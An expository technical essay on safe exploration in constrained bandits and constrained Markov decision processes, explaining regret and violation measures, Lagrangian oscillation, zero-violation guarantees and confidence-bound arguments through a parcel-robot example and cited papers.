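# Satisfying constraints with high probability while learning: what guarantees of zero or bounded violation require

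## The learning problem and its vocabulary

Safe exploration is the study of learning algorithms that must respect a limit while they are still finding out how their environment works. The limit might apply to a drug's side effects, a radio transmitter's power output, or how often a vehicle brakes hard. Someone who knew the consequences of every action could work out the best behaviour within the limit in advance, but a learning algorithm discovers them only by acting, so some of its early actions may break the limit. Theorists therefore try to prove bounds on both the algorithm's regret (the reward it loses while learning) and its violation (the amount by which it exceeds the limit).

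### Learning by trial

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the general task as learning to act well in an unknown environment from the data that one's own actions produce. On each turn, the algorithm, called the *learner*, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the action turned out. Rewards are noisy, so the same action can bring a high reward on one turn and a low one on another. The goal is to do well on average.

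The simplest version of the learning problem is the *bandit*, in which the learner chooses an action in each round and its choice has no effect on what the next round offers. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. This is why the actions are called *arms*. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so in some rounds it has to pull arms that it has no present reason to prefer.

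Foster and Rakhlin give a small example of a learner that stops gathering information too early. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial and the learner never plays it again, losing an average of 1/4 per round from then on. Trying actions to gain information is *exploration*, and playing the action that already looks best is *exploitation*. After its first two rounds, this learner only exploits, so it can't correct a bad first estimate of the better arm.

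### Adding a cost and a budget

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study bandits in which each arm produces a noisy *cost* as well as a noisy reward. In every round, the learner must keep the expected cost of what it plays at or below a threshold τ, the *budget*. For example, a drug may relieve a symptom (reward) but cause side effects (cost), and an app's notifications may raise engagement but lead some customers to switch them off. The budget limits each round separately, whereas in the knapsack bandit every pull uses up part of a single stock and play ends when the stock runs out.

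Suppose a robot carries parcels across an office building. Its reward is the number of minutes it saves compared with the slowest acceptable trip, its cost is the number of near-collisions with people, and its budget is an average of one near-collision per trip. It has long used a service corridor, which saves no time and has an expected cost of 0.4. It has never tried two faster routes: the lobby, which saves three minutes at an expected cost of 0.7, and the loading bay, which saves six minutes at an expected cost of 1.6. The robot does not know the figures for either faster route, so as far as it can tell, each could be within budget or far over it.

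"Safe" in this setting usually means safe on average. Suppose each of the 20 steps in the corridor trip carries an independent 2% chance of a near-collision. About 6% of trips will then have two or more near-collisions, but the corridor still counts as safe because its expected cost is 0.4. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a bad trip. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that it often isn't, particularly where the action changes the spread of outcomes as well as their average. For example, moving a robot faster can widen the range of its next positions because of friction or sensor noise. They require the *realized* cost in each round to stay below τ with a chosen probability, which is stricter than the bound on expected cost used in most of the theory.

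### Adding states

Treating a whole route as one arm hides a good deal. The robot makes a string of decisions, each of which changes where it is and what it can do next. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. In the version that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use, it has these parts:

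- a finite set S of states (where the robot is, how crowded the place looks) and a finite set A of actions (which way to turn);
- a horizon H, the number of steps in one *episode* (one delivery), and a number K of episodes;
- the *dynamics* P, where P_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s at step h leads to state s′;
- a reward function r and a cost function c, each giving a value between 0 and 1 for every state and action;
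- the budget τ, a number between 0 and H.

A *policy* π gives the probability of taking each action in every state at every step. Before each episode, the learner chooses a policy using the data from earlier episodes. It then runs the policy for H steps and observes the states it visits, along with a noisy reward and a noisy cost at each step. It learns nothing directly about states it did not visit.

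Every policy has an expected total reward over an episode, V_r(π), and an expected total cost:

V_c(π) = expected value of c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H)

The average is over the randomness of the dynamics and of the policy itself. The problem is then

maximize V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ.

A CMDP with a single state and H = 1 is a constrained bandit, so results often appear first for bandits and then for CMDPs.

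Limiting the expected total cost is a modelling choice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. Other formulations limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with certainty. Wachi and colleagues think the expected total is popular because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, so one can add the two with a weight and reuse existing methods.

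If the learner knew P, r and c, it could solve the problem by linear programming, a routine computation. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not, as *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) points out. In the robot example, the best fixed route within budget is the lobby, which saves three minutes. A robot that chooses at random, taking the lobby on two trips out of three and the loading bay on the third, has an expected cost of exactly 1 and saves four minutes on average. The constraint permits this even though a third of the trips go through a place whose own expected cost is well over the budget.

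### Feasibility, slack and the Slater condition

A policy is *feasible*, or safe, if V_c(π) ≤ τ, and *strictly feasible* if V_c(π) < τ. Its *slack* is the difference between budget and cost, τ − V_c(π). A *safe baseline policy* is a safe policy that the learner knows beforehand. Its expected cost is usually written c0, so its slack is τ − c0. The corridor has slack 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The lobby-and-bay mixture is feasible with zero slack, which is common for optimal policies because spending unused budget would often earn more reward. Pacchiano and colleagues call the slack of a known safe action its "safety gap", and other authors call it a margin.

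The *Slater condition* is the assumption that at least one strictly feasible policy exists:

there is a policy π with V_c(π) < τ.

If there are several constraints, the same policy must strictly satisfy all of them. The condition rules out problems in which every feasible policy uses exactly the full budget, because even a tiny error in estimating a cost could then make the learner exceed it.

Under the Slater condition, the environment has a strictly safe policy, but the learner may not know which policy it is. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy's existence doesn't keep the learner safe without that knowledge, so it states existence and knowledge as two separate assumptions. In other theorems in this area, "assume a strictly safe policy" can mean either, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

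The slack of the policy in hand can also be much smaller than the largest slack available. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, keep two numbers apart. Their d is the margin of the policy the learner starts with, computed from an upper bound on that policy's cost. Their ρ, the Slater margin, is the largest slack that any policy attains:

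ρ = max over π of (τ − V_c(π)),

with the smallest slack across constraints taking the place of the bracket when there are several. Imagine that the office building has a courtyard path, as slow as the corridor but nearly empty, with an expected cost of 0.1. Nobody has told the robot about it. Then d is 0.6 and ρ is 0.9. The robot knows the first number, and would have to discover the second.

### What the learner knows at the start

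Two theorems can give the same guarantee on violation but differ greatly in usefulness, because one assumes the learner has far more information. Almost all such theorems assume the learner knows the budget, the states and the actions, but their other assumptions differ.

| Setting | The learner starts with | The learner has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Pacchiano and colleagues) | one safe action with its reward and cost; limits on the noise and on the size of the unknown parameters | reward and cost of all other actions |
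| CMDP, zero violation (Liu and colleagues) | a strictly safe policy and its cost c0 | rewards, costs, dynamics |
| CMDP, bounded violation (Liu and colleagues) | the number c0, but no policy that attains it | rewards, costs, dynamics, and a safe policy |
| CMDP with changing rewards (Zuo and Stradi) | a strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | costs, dynamics, the Slater margin ρ; rewards may shift arbitrarily between episodes |

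Some of these requirements are easier to meet or relax than they look. A safe policy is often already available. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest a company's current strategy, and Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based driving controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. For the zero-violation case, Liu and colleagues show how to drop the assumption that the policy's exact cost, c0, is known, and Li and colleagues do the same by estimating the cost conservatively. However, when Li and colleagues also remove the safe policy, their guarantee weakens from no violation to a constant total amount of violation.

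Sometimes the structure of the problem guarantees a safe action. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a dose of zero produces zero cost, so the learner always has a safe dose to start with.

Unknown dynamics add a difficulty that bandits do not have, because an action that incurs no cost itself can still lead to a state where costs are high. The robot incurs no cost by turning left at the junction, for example, but it may end up in a crowded lobby with no quick way out. To bound the cost of a policy, the learner therefore has to bound the probability of reaching each state the policy might lead to.

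### Why exploring conflicts with staying safe

A learner can measure the cost of an action only by taking it. The same is true of reward, but the learner can make up for a mistake about reward later. A learner that must satisfy the constraint in every episode can't try an action to find out whether it is allowed. Bura and colleagues point out that the set of safe policies depends on the unknown dynamics, so the learner does not know which policies it may use to learn those dynamics.

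Safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. The problem would be easier if only the final policy had to be safe, because the learner could then explore freely without its violations during training being counted, as in a simulator.

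The learner also cannot rely on chance to find what it needs. Foster and Rakhlin describe a chain of H steps, each with two actions, that gives a reward only if every choice is right. Random choices succeed with probability 1 in 2^H, which for 20 steps is about one episode in a million. To explore well, the learner has to seek out the parts of the environment where it has the least information, and its predictions of cost are least reliable there.

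Running only the known safe policy does not help much either. After driving the corridor ten thousand times, the robot can know that route's expected cost to within one or two hundredths, but it will have learned nothing about the lobby. Li and colleagues state more generally that if the learner runs only policies it already knows to be safe, the data may not be enough to find the best safe policies.

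Slack in the budget lets the robot try the lobby. Suppose it assumes the worst there, a near-collision at every one of the 20 steps, for a cost of 20. If it takes the lobby with probability p and the corridor otherwise, its expected cost is at most 20p + 0.4(1 − p), which stays within the budget of 1 as long as p is no more than 0.6/19.6, or about 3%. The robot can therefore try the lobby on roughly one trip in 33 without breaking the constraint, whatever the lobby is like. As results come in, the worst case it has to allow for drops and p can rise. If the corridor's expected cost were 0.94, the slack would be only 0.06 and the robot could try the lobby on about one trip in 320. With no slack, it could not try the lobby at all. The constraint applies to the expected cost of the randomized policy, so the robot has no assurance about what it will meet on the trips when it takes the lobby.

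## What a regret bound counts and what a violation bound counts

When a robot learns its routes over 10,000 trips, its regret is the total reward it loses, and its violation is the total amount by which it exceeds the constraint limit. Both totals depend heavily on how we count trips in which the robot does better than required, because credit from those trips can hide failures in others.

### Regret

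Let π_k be the policy that the learner plays in episode k, and let π* be the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint. The regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = sum over k = 1, …, K of [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)].

Many theorems bound regret by a constant times √K, usually with some logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. If it were 1 and there were no logarithmic factors, the learner would lose at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, or an average of 0.01 per episode, and the bound on the average loss would shrink as K grew.

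An upper bound on regret gives no information about safety, because it compares the learner's policy π_k, which may violate the constraint, with π*, the best policy that satisfies it. Suppose a robot's best safe policy saves four minutes per trip on average. Taking the loading bay every time would save six minutes, at an expected cost of 1.6 against a budget of 1. The robot's regret would then be −2 per trip and −20,000 after 10,000 trips, which satisfies any positive upper bound even though its expected cost exceeds the budget on every trip.

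*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) shows this effect in a simulated building. Each day, the learner chose one of eight thermostat schedules. It tried to reduce energy use while keeping discomfort within an average budget of 10 kelvin-hours outside a comfortable temperature range per day. The algorithm adds a weighted penalty for discomfort to the energy loss. With the weight capped at 0.1, too low to enforce the budget, discomfort stayed near 29 and the energy loss was 0.057, well below the 0.099 of the best safe policy. With a cap of 5, discomfort settled close to the budget and the energy loss rose to 0.101.

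Pandit and colleagues also prove that a policy can beat the best safe policy only by exceeding the budget, and then by at most λ* times the excess, where λ* is the reward that one more unit of budget would add. When the robot swaps the lobby for the loading bay, it saves three more minutes but has 0.9 more near-collisions, so λ* is about 3.33 minutes per near-collision. Taking the bay every time exceeds the budget by 0.6 near-collisions and gains two minutes, which equals the limit of 0.6 times λ*.

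*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) also defines a positive-part regret, which replaces each term of the sum with max(0, V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)). An episode that earns more than π* counts as zero, so gains from unsafe episodes can't offset losses in other episodes.

### Signed and positive-part violation

Costs can be totalled in the same two ways:

Signed violation(K) = sum over k of [V_c(π_k) − τ]

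Positive-part violation(K) = sum over k of max(0, V_c(π_k) − τ).

If there are several constraints, Efroni and colleagues compute the total for each one and report the largest. Other authors call the signed total "weak" or "soft" and the positive-part total "strong", "hard" or "clipped".

Suppose the budget is 5 and the learner alternates between a policy with expected cost 3 and one with expected cost 7. Each pair of episodes adds −2 and +2 to the signed violation, so it is 0 after 10,000 episodes. The positive-part violation is 10,000, because half of the episodes are unsafe and each of those 5,000 exceeds the budget by 2.

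Regret can be zero in the same run if the cautious policy earns one unit less than the best safe policy and the unsafe one earns one unit more, because those differences cancel too. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* and compare it to a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too carefully in the next.

A low signed total is also weak evidence that the deployed policy is safe. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, point out that a deployed robot runs a single policy, which may be unsafe even if the average over training was safe. In the alternating example, an engineer who stops training after an even number of episodes and keeps the last policy deploys the one with cost 7.

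The phrase "bounded violation" needs care for the same reason. In their guarantee of bounded violation, Liu and colleagues sum the signed differences before taking the positive part. The alternating learner easily meets this kind of bound, since its signed total never exceeds 2.

### Why common algorithms oscillate

The alternating learner is artificial, but a popular family of algorithms behaves much like it. *Lagrangian* methods put a price λ on cost and look for the policy that maximizes V_r(π) − λV_c(π). After each episode, they raise the price if the policy was over budget and lower it if the policy was under:

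new λ = max(0, λ + η[V_c(π_k) − τ]),

where η is a small step size. Each update adds at least η times the signed difference to λ. If λ starts at zero, the signed violation can therefore be no larger than the final λ divided by η. If λ stays below a constant and η is 1/√K, the signed violation is at most of order √K. The argument limits only the net total, so it gives no bound on the positive part.

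Suppose the robot already knows what every route costs, so that the method alone is responsible for any violations. It starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.01, and on each trip it takes the route with the best value of minutes saved minus λ times expected cost. While λ is below 3.33, that route is the loading bay, so the robot takes it about 556 times in a row. From then on, each trip through the bay raises λ by 0.006 and each trip through the lobby lowers it by 0.003. The robot settles into taking the bay on one trip in three. After 10,000 trips, the totals are roughly as follows:

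- regret is −1,100;
- signed violation is 330;
- positive-part violation is 2,200, from about 3,700 trips over budget.

A longer run would not fix this. The robot never settles on the safe mixture of the two routes, so the positive-part violation keeps growing by about 0.2 per trip. Müller and colleagues stress that such cancellation comes from the method's oscillation and is not just a weakness in the proofs.

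Experiments show the same pattern. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated robot with a cost limit of 200 and found that the cost and the Lagrange multiplier both oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier respond to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess. This worked well in practice but had no guarantee. In a toy problem in *Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation* (2020), a standard gradient method swung back and forth across the boundary of the safe region, with very high positive-part violation but very small signed violation.

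Pandit and colleagues compute a new penalty weight in each round instead of accumulating one. They use the smallest weight, up to a cap, that brings the estimated cost down to the budget, so slack from earlier rounds has no effect. They tested this on the building and on a simulated quadrotor drone, where the cost was how far the drone overshot its target height. Two methods that accumulate signed differences had six to nine times as much positive-part violation, and their policies exceeded the budget about four times as often on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

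A Lagrangian method could use the clipped excess, max(0, V_c(π) − τ), in place of the signed difference, but many proofs would then lose their bound on the Lagrange multiplier. Those proofs rely on the Slater condition, which requires a policy that satisfies the constraint strictly, and no policy can strictly satisfy the clipped constraint because the clipped excess is never below zero. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) gives this as the reason the condition does not lead to a constant bound on positive-part violation in its setting.

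### What a bound of order √K permits

A positive-part bound rules out cancellation but still leaves the learner a good deal of freedom. Take a bound of exactly √K, which is 100 at K = 10,000. All of these runs satisfy it:

- one hundred episodes exceed the budget by 1;
- every episode exceeds the budget by 0.01;
- five episodes exceed the budget by 19, the most that is possible with 20 steps and a budget of 1.

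A bound of 100 on the total violation allows at most 1,000 episodes to exceed the budget by 0.1 or more, since 1,000 times 0.1 is 100. The bound doesn't restrict when these episodes happen, and most are likely to come early, while the learner's estimates are poor.

Summing the squares of the excesses distinguishes the three runs, giving 100 for the hundred moderate violations, 1 for the ten thousand tiny ones and 1,805 for the five extreme ones. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) bounds this squared total, so that a few large violations count for more than many small ones. In online convex optimization, the paper's setting, the learner picks a point in each round and then sees the loss function for that round. For a smooth constraint and a nearly safe starting point, the paper also gives a bound of order T^(−1/6) on the excess in every single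 round, where T is the number of rounds. At 10,000 rounds that is about 0.2 times a constant.

The constants in a violation bound can matter more than its square-root growth. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the positive-part bound for an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues as H²√(S²AK), leaving out logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this comes to 800,000 after 10,000 episodes. The largest possible violation over those episodes is below 200,000, so the bound rules out nothing. It falls below the largest possible violation only after about 160,000 episodes.

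*Zero violation* removes the freedom to exceed the budget in any episode. Liu and colleagues write it as

probability that V_c(π_k) ≤ τ for every k = 1, …, K is at least 1 − δ.

The positive-part violation is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is zero exactly when every episode's policy is safe. The signed violation can be zero even when some policies are unsafe, because episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can cancel out the violations.

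### Expected and realized cost

Even zero violation limits only the expected cost. Suppose a collision costs 1 and the budget allows an expected cost of 0.1 per episode. A learner that uses its full budget in every episode has zero violation, but it will have about 1,000 collisions in 10,000 episodes. The designer would have to set the budget at 0.0001 to expect only one collision in the whole run.

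A policy's expected cost can reveal little about individual episodes. Suppose the alternating learner instead tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the policies with costs 3 and 7. It is then playing one randomized policy with expected cost 5, so its positive-part violation drops from 10,000 to zero. But it still runs each policy about half the time, so the number of bad episodes is about the same.

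Clipping each episode's observed cost instead of its expected cost gives a stricter constraint because, as Pandit and colleagues note, the average of the clipped costs is always at least as large as the clipped average. By this count, even the robot's safe service corridor would accumulate a violation of about 680 over 10,000 trips, all of it from the few trips with two or more near-collisions.

The limit that Dragazis and Pacchiano place on realized cost takes a precise form in their dosing model. In each round, the learner sees a context X, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The cost is

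C = g(a) × [c(X) + noise],

where g is a known, increasing dose-response function with g(0) = 0, and c is unknown. A dose is certain to keep C ≤ τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

g(a) × [c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))] ≤ τ,

where κ is a limit on the spread of the noise. Suppose that c(X) is 0.5, κ is 0.2, τ is 0.6 and δ is 0.01. A full dose has an expected cost of 0.5, so a limit on expected cost would allow it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2, however, the realized cost will exceed 0.6 in about 31% of rounds. The stricter rule limits g(a) to 0.54, roughly half a dose if g(a) = a.

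The learner does not know c, so it plans with the highest cost that is plausible given its data. The true cost may lie outside the plausible range, which adds a second failure probability. With linear rewards and costs, regret is of order d√T over T rounds, where d is the number of features in the context. Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against a learner that knows the true rewards and costs but must obey the same limit on realized cost.

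In the paper's synthetic experiments, 0.02% of rounds went over the limit, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that controls only expected cost. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the other algorithm was built for a weaker requirement. The comparison mainly shows how much the two requirements differ.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian (extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a given spread) and must scale with the dose in the known way that g describes. The learner must also know κ or a valid upper bound on it. The guarantee fails if the environment occasionally produces a far larger cost than κ allows for, and such rare events are hard to detect from limited data. The requirement also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.01 it permits about 100 rounds over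 the limit in 10,000.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, go further and require the accumulated cost to stay within budget at every moment of an episode, with certainty. They give the example of a car, which can run only on the fuel in its tank, not on an expected amount. They prove that an optimal policy under an expected-cost limit can violate this requirement by an arbitrarily large amount. Planning is also harder under the stricter requirement. A policy must track the cost so far, and finding the best one is NP-hard even when the environment is fully known, because the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) is a special case.

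### Limits per step, per episode and over the long run

The right measure also depends on the period over which harm adds up. A long-run limit applies to the total or average over the whole run, so it lets slack in some rounds cancel violations in others. That suits an advertising budget, where an underspend on Monday offsets an overspend on Tuesday. Such a limit is unsuitable for automated anaesthesia, an example from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), because a few severe breaches may do harm that later caution can't undo.

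A per-episode limit, V_c(π_k) ≤ τ, prevents low cost in one episode from offsetting high cost in another, but still allows offsetting between steps of the same episode. The robot could incur its whole budget of one expected near-collision at a single crowded doorway. A per-step limit constrains the cost at every step and requires its own algorithms. If the robot kept its expected cost at or below 0.05 at each of 20 steps, it would also meet the per-episode budget of 1, but meeting that budget does not guarantee that it meets the per-step limit.

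Slack in one context can also cancel a violation in another. In the building experiment, the budget applies to average discomfort over different kinds of day, so a safe policy may let the building get too cold on the hardest days if it does better on mild ones. Pandit and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for a budget that applies in every context, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. This requires assuming that a strictly safe choice exists in every context, while the average version needs only a policy that is strictly safe on average.

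### How the field moved from signed totals to zero

Researchers in online convex optimization began using signed totals partly to reduce computation. Yuan and Lamperski recount that keeping every choice inside a complicated safe region can take a lot of calculation in each round, so in 2012 Mahdavi and colleagues required only that the signed total stay small. In 2018, Yuan and Lamperski objected that cautious rounds could then cancel out violations.

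Efroni and colleagues brought the distinction to constrained reinforcement learning in 2020. They proved positive-part bounds of order √K for two algorithms based on linear programming. For two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation, they could prove only signed bounds, and they left open whether stronger ones were possible. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) was the first to show that they were, using an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues followed with an efficient algorithm in 2024. Zuo and colleagues have since reduced total positive-part violation to a nearly constant amount.

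Work on zero violation began at about the same time. In 2020, Zheng and Ratliff achieved zero violation for known dynamics. Yu and colleagues credit Simão and colleagues with an algorithm that kept every episode safe, under assumptions about the dynamics and without a regret bound. They also credit Liu and colleagues with being the first to combine zero violation and a regret bound when the dynamics are unknown. Both of these papers appeared in 2021.

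The table below applies each measure to the learner that alternates between expected costs of 3 and 7 for 10,000 episodes, with a budget of 5.

| Measure | What it adds up or requires | Alternating learner | What a good result still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k), summed | can be 0 | unsafe policies in every episode |
| Signed violation | V_c(π_k) − τ, summed | 0 | any number of unsafe episodes, if cautious ones offset them |
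| Positive-part violation | max(0, V_c(π_k) − τ), summed | 10,000 | a few large excesses or many small ones |
| Squared violation | the square of each positive part, summed | 20,000 | many small excesses |
| Zero violation | V_c(π_k) ≤ τ in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | fails in 5,000 episodes | costly individual episodes |
| Realized-cost limit | C ≤ τ in each round, with probability at least 1 − δ | depends on the spread of costs | about a fraction δ of rounds over the limit |
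| Anytime limit | accumulated cost within budget throughout each episode, with certainty | fails | the whole budget spent in one step |

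## What "with high probability throughout learning" promises

A guarantee of zero violation makes one statement about a whole run of K episodes:

P(V_c(π_k) ≤ τ for every k = 1, …, K) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random data that the learner collects. V_c(π_k) is an expected cost, so it is a fixed number once the learner has chosen π_k. But the learner chooses π_k from noisy observations, which can lead it to underestimate a policy's cost. The failure probability δ bounds the probability that this leads to an unsafe policy.

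### Where "for every k" belongs

Moving "for every k" outside the probability gives a much weaker guarantee:

for every k = 1, …, K, P(V_c(π_k) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the guarantee applies to each policy separately with δ = 0.01, each policy may have a 1% chance of being unsafe, so a run of 10,000 rounds may contain 100 unsafe policies on average. Under the joint guarantee, at least 99% of runs contain no unsafe policy. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence intervals. An ordinary interval is valid at one sample size fixed in advance, while a *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value.

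The round-by-round guarantee doesn't specify how unsafe rounds are distributed across runs. If failures in different rounds were independent, the chance of a run with none would be 0.99^10,000, or about 1 in 10^44. If they all fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would have no unsafe rounds and the rest would be unsafe from start to finish. Real learners reuse old data in every new estimate, so one misleading batch can affect many rounds. *On the Proportion of Time that a Conventional Confidence Interval Covers* (2026) analyses an ordinary confidence interval recomputed after each observation. In most runs the interval contains the true mean more often than the nominal rate, but in a few it misses a substantial share of the time. A learner that relied on such intervals would probably have far fewer than 100 unsafe rounds in most runs and far more in a few.

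The joint guarantee also protects anyone who decides when to stop by looking at the results, because if every round is safe, the chosen round is too. Suppose an engineer watches the robot train and deploys its policy when the estimates look best. The estimates may look best because they underestimate cost, so the engineer could pick exactly the rounds in which the policy is unsafe. A 1% failure rate in each round gives no assurance about a round chosen this way. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) lists validity at any stopping time among the main benefits of a confidence sequence.

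The same change strengthens a bound on total violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds positive-part violation by a constant times √t for every episode t at once, so the bound after 100 episodes is a tenth of the bound after 10,000. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 16δ, because its proof combines several events that can each fail. For 99% confidence, δ must be about 0.0006, which loosens the bound only slightly because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

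### From one estimate to a whole run

Suppose the robot wants to estimate the chance of a near-collision at one doorway. Each pass through the doorway gives a cost of 0 or 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 is far from the true mean:

P(|average − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a *confidence radius*:

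ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The confidence set consists of the values within this radius of the average. To get a radius of 0.05 at δ = 0.01, the robot needs about 1,060 passes.

That covers one estimate at one time. To cover a whole run, theorists use the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on one another. To keep the total failure probability over 10,000 rounds at 0.01, the robot can allow each round 0.000001. It then needs

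n = ln(2/0.000001) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,900 passes.

With a total δ of 0.000001, each round gets 10^(−10) and the robot needs about 4,700 passes. Reducing the failure probability by a factor of 10,000 therefore takes only 63% more data.

This argument has a gap, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of observations fixed in advance, whereas the robot decides where to go based on what it has seen. If it avoids a doorway after a few bad passes, it keeps an unlucky average that further visits would have corrected. Liu and colleagues close the gap with a thought experiment. For each state, action and step, they imagine a stack of K independent outcomes, fixed before learning starts. Each visit reveals the next outcome. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to the first n outcomes for every n from 1 to K, then take a union bound over all of them, which covers the robot's average however many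 visits it makes.

If the length of the run is unknown, δ can't be divided by K. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead gives each sample size n a share of δ, and the shares shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is at most δ. With shares of δ/(n(n + 1)), for example, the doorway estimate needs about 4,400 passes at δ = 0.01. More refined methods are less conservative. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs a sequence of intervals that stay less than twice as wide as standard large-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in time.

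### The good event

A CMDP has many unknown quantities, and the learner's estimates of all of them must be accurate at once. Liu and colleagues use a single radius for each state s, action a and step h in episode k:

β = √(Z / max(1, N)), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).

N is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Their *good event* requires the following to hold in every episode, for every state, action and step:

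- the estimated reward is within β of the true reward;
- the estimated cost is within β of the true cost;
- the estimated probability of moving to each next state is within β of the true probability.

The event also includes a second bound on the transition probabilities, which is tighter for rare transitions, and two conditions on how quickly visits accumulate. The bounds on the estimates together fail with probability at most δ/2, and each visit condition fails with probability at most δ/4, so the whole event holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

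With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, the part about estimates alone combines 176 million statements. At δ = 0.01, Z is only about 25.6, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of statements. The table shows how many observations each kind of guarantee needs for a radius of 0.05. The last row counts visits to one state and action at one step.

| What must hold | Observations at δ = 0.01 | Observations at δ = 0.000001 |
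|---|---|---|
| one estimate, at one fixed time | 1,060 | 2,900 |
| one estimate, throughout 10,000 rounds | 2,900 | 4,700 |
| one estimate, for a run of any length | 4,400 | 6,400 |
| all estimates in the CMDP, throughout 10,000 episodes | 10,200 | 13,900 |

The last row is impossible in this example because an estimate would need 10,200 visits, but there are only 10,000 episodes and each passes through each step once. Because of the logarithm, greater certainty requires few additional visits, but the total can still be too high.

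Once Liu and colleagues have bounded the probability of the good event, the rest of the safety proof is deterministic. On the good event, the confidence sets always contain the true costs and dynamics, so a policy's highest plausible cost under those sets is at least its true cost. Every policy the learner plays is therefore safe if it plays only policies whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does this once it has enough data to leave its safe baseline policy. In the doorway example, an estimate of 0.30 with a radius of 0.05 gives a highest plausible cost of 0.35, so the robot can use the doorway under a limit of 0.36 but not under a limit of 0.34.

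The event concerns the parts of the model. If the estimates of those parts are accurate, they give a valid upper limit on the cost of every policy at once. The limit must cover every policy because a learner that searches for a low-cost policy will tend to find ones whose costs it has underestimated. A union bound over policies would be impossible, since there are infinitely many randomized policies and each would need its own share of δ.

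### What δ does not cover

The guarantee puts no limit on how bad a failed run can be. At the largest possible excess, 19 per episode, the robot's positive-part violation over 10,000 episodes would be 190,000. If 1% of runs failed that badly and the other 99% had no violation, the average over all runs would be 1,900. An algorithm that guaranteed a total violation of at most 100 in every run would have a lower average. Many failures would probably be much milder, because an estimate just outside its confidence set tends to produce a policy just over budget, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. To keep the worst-case average below 1, a designer would need a δ of about 0.000005.

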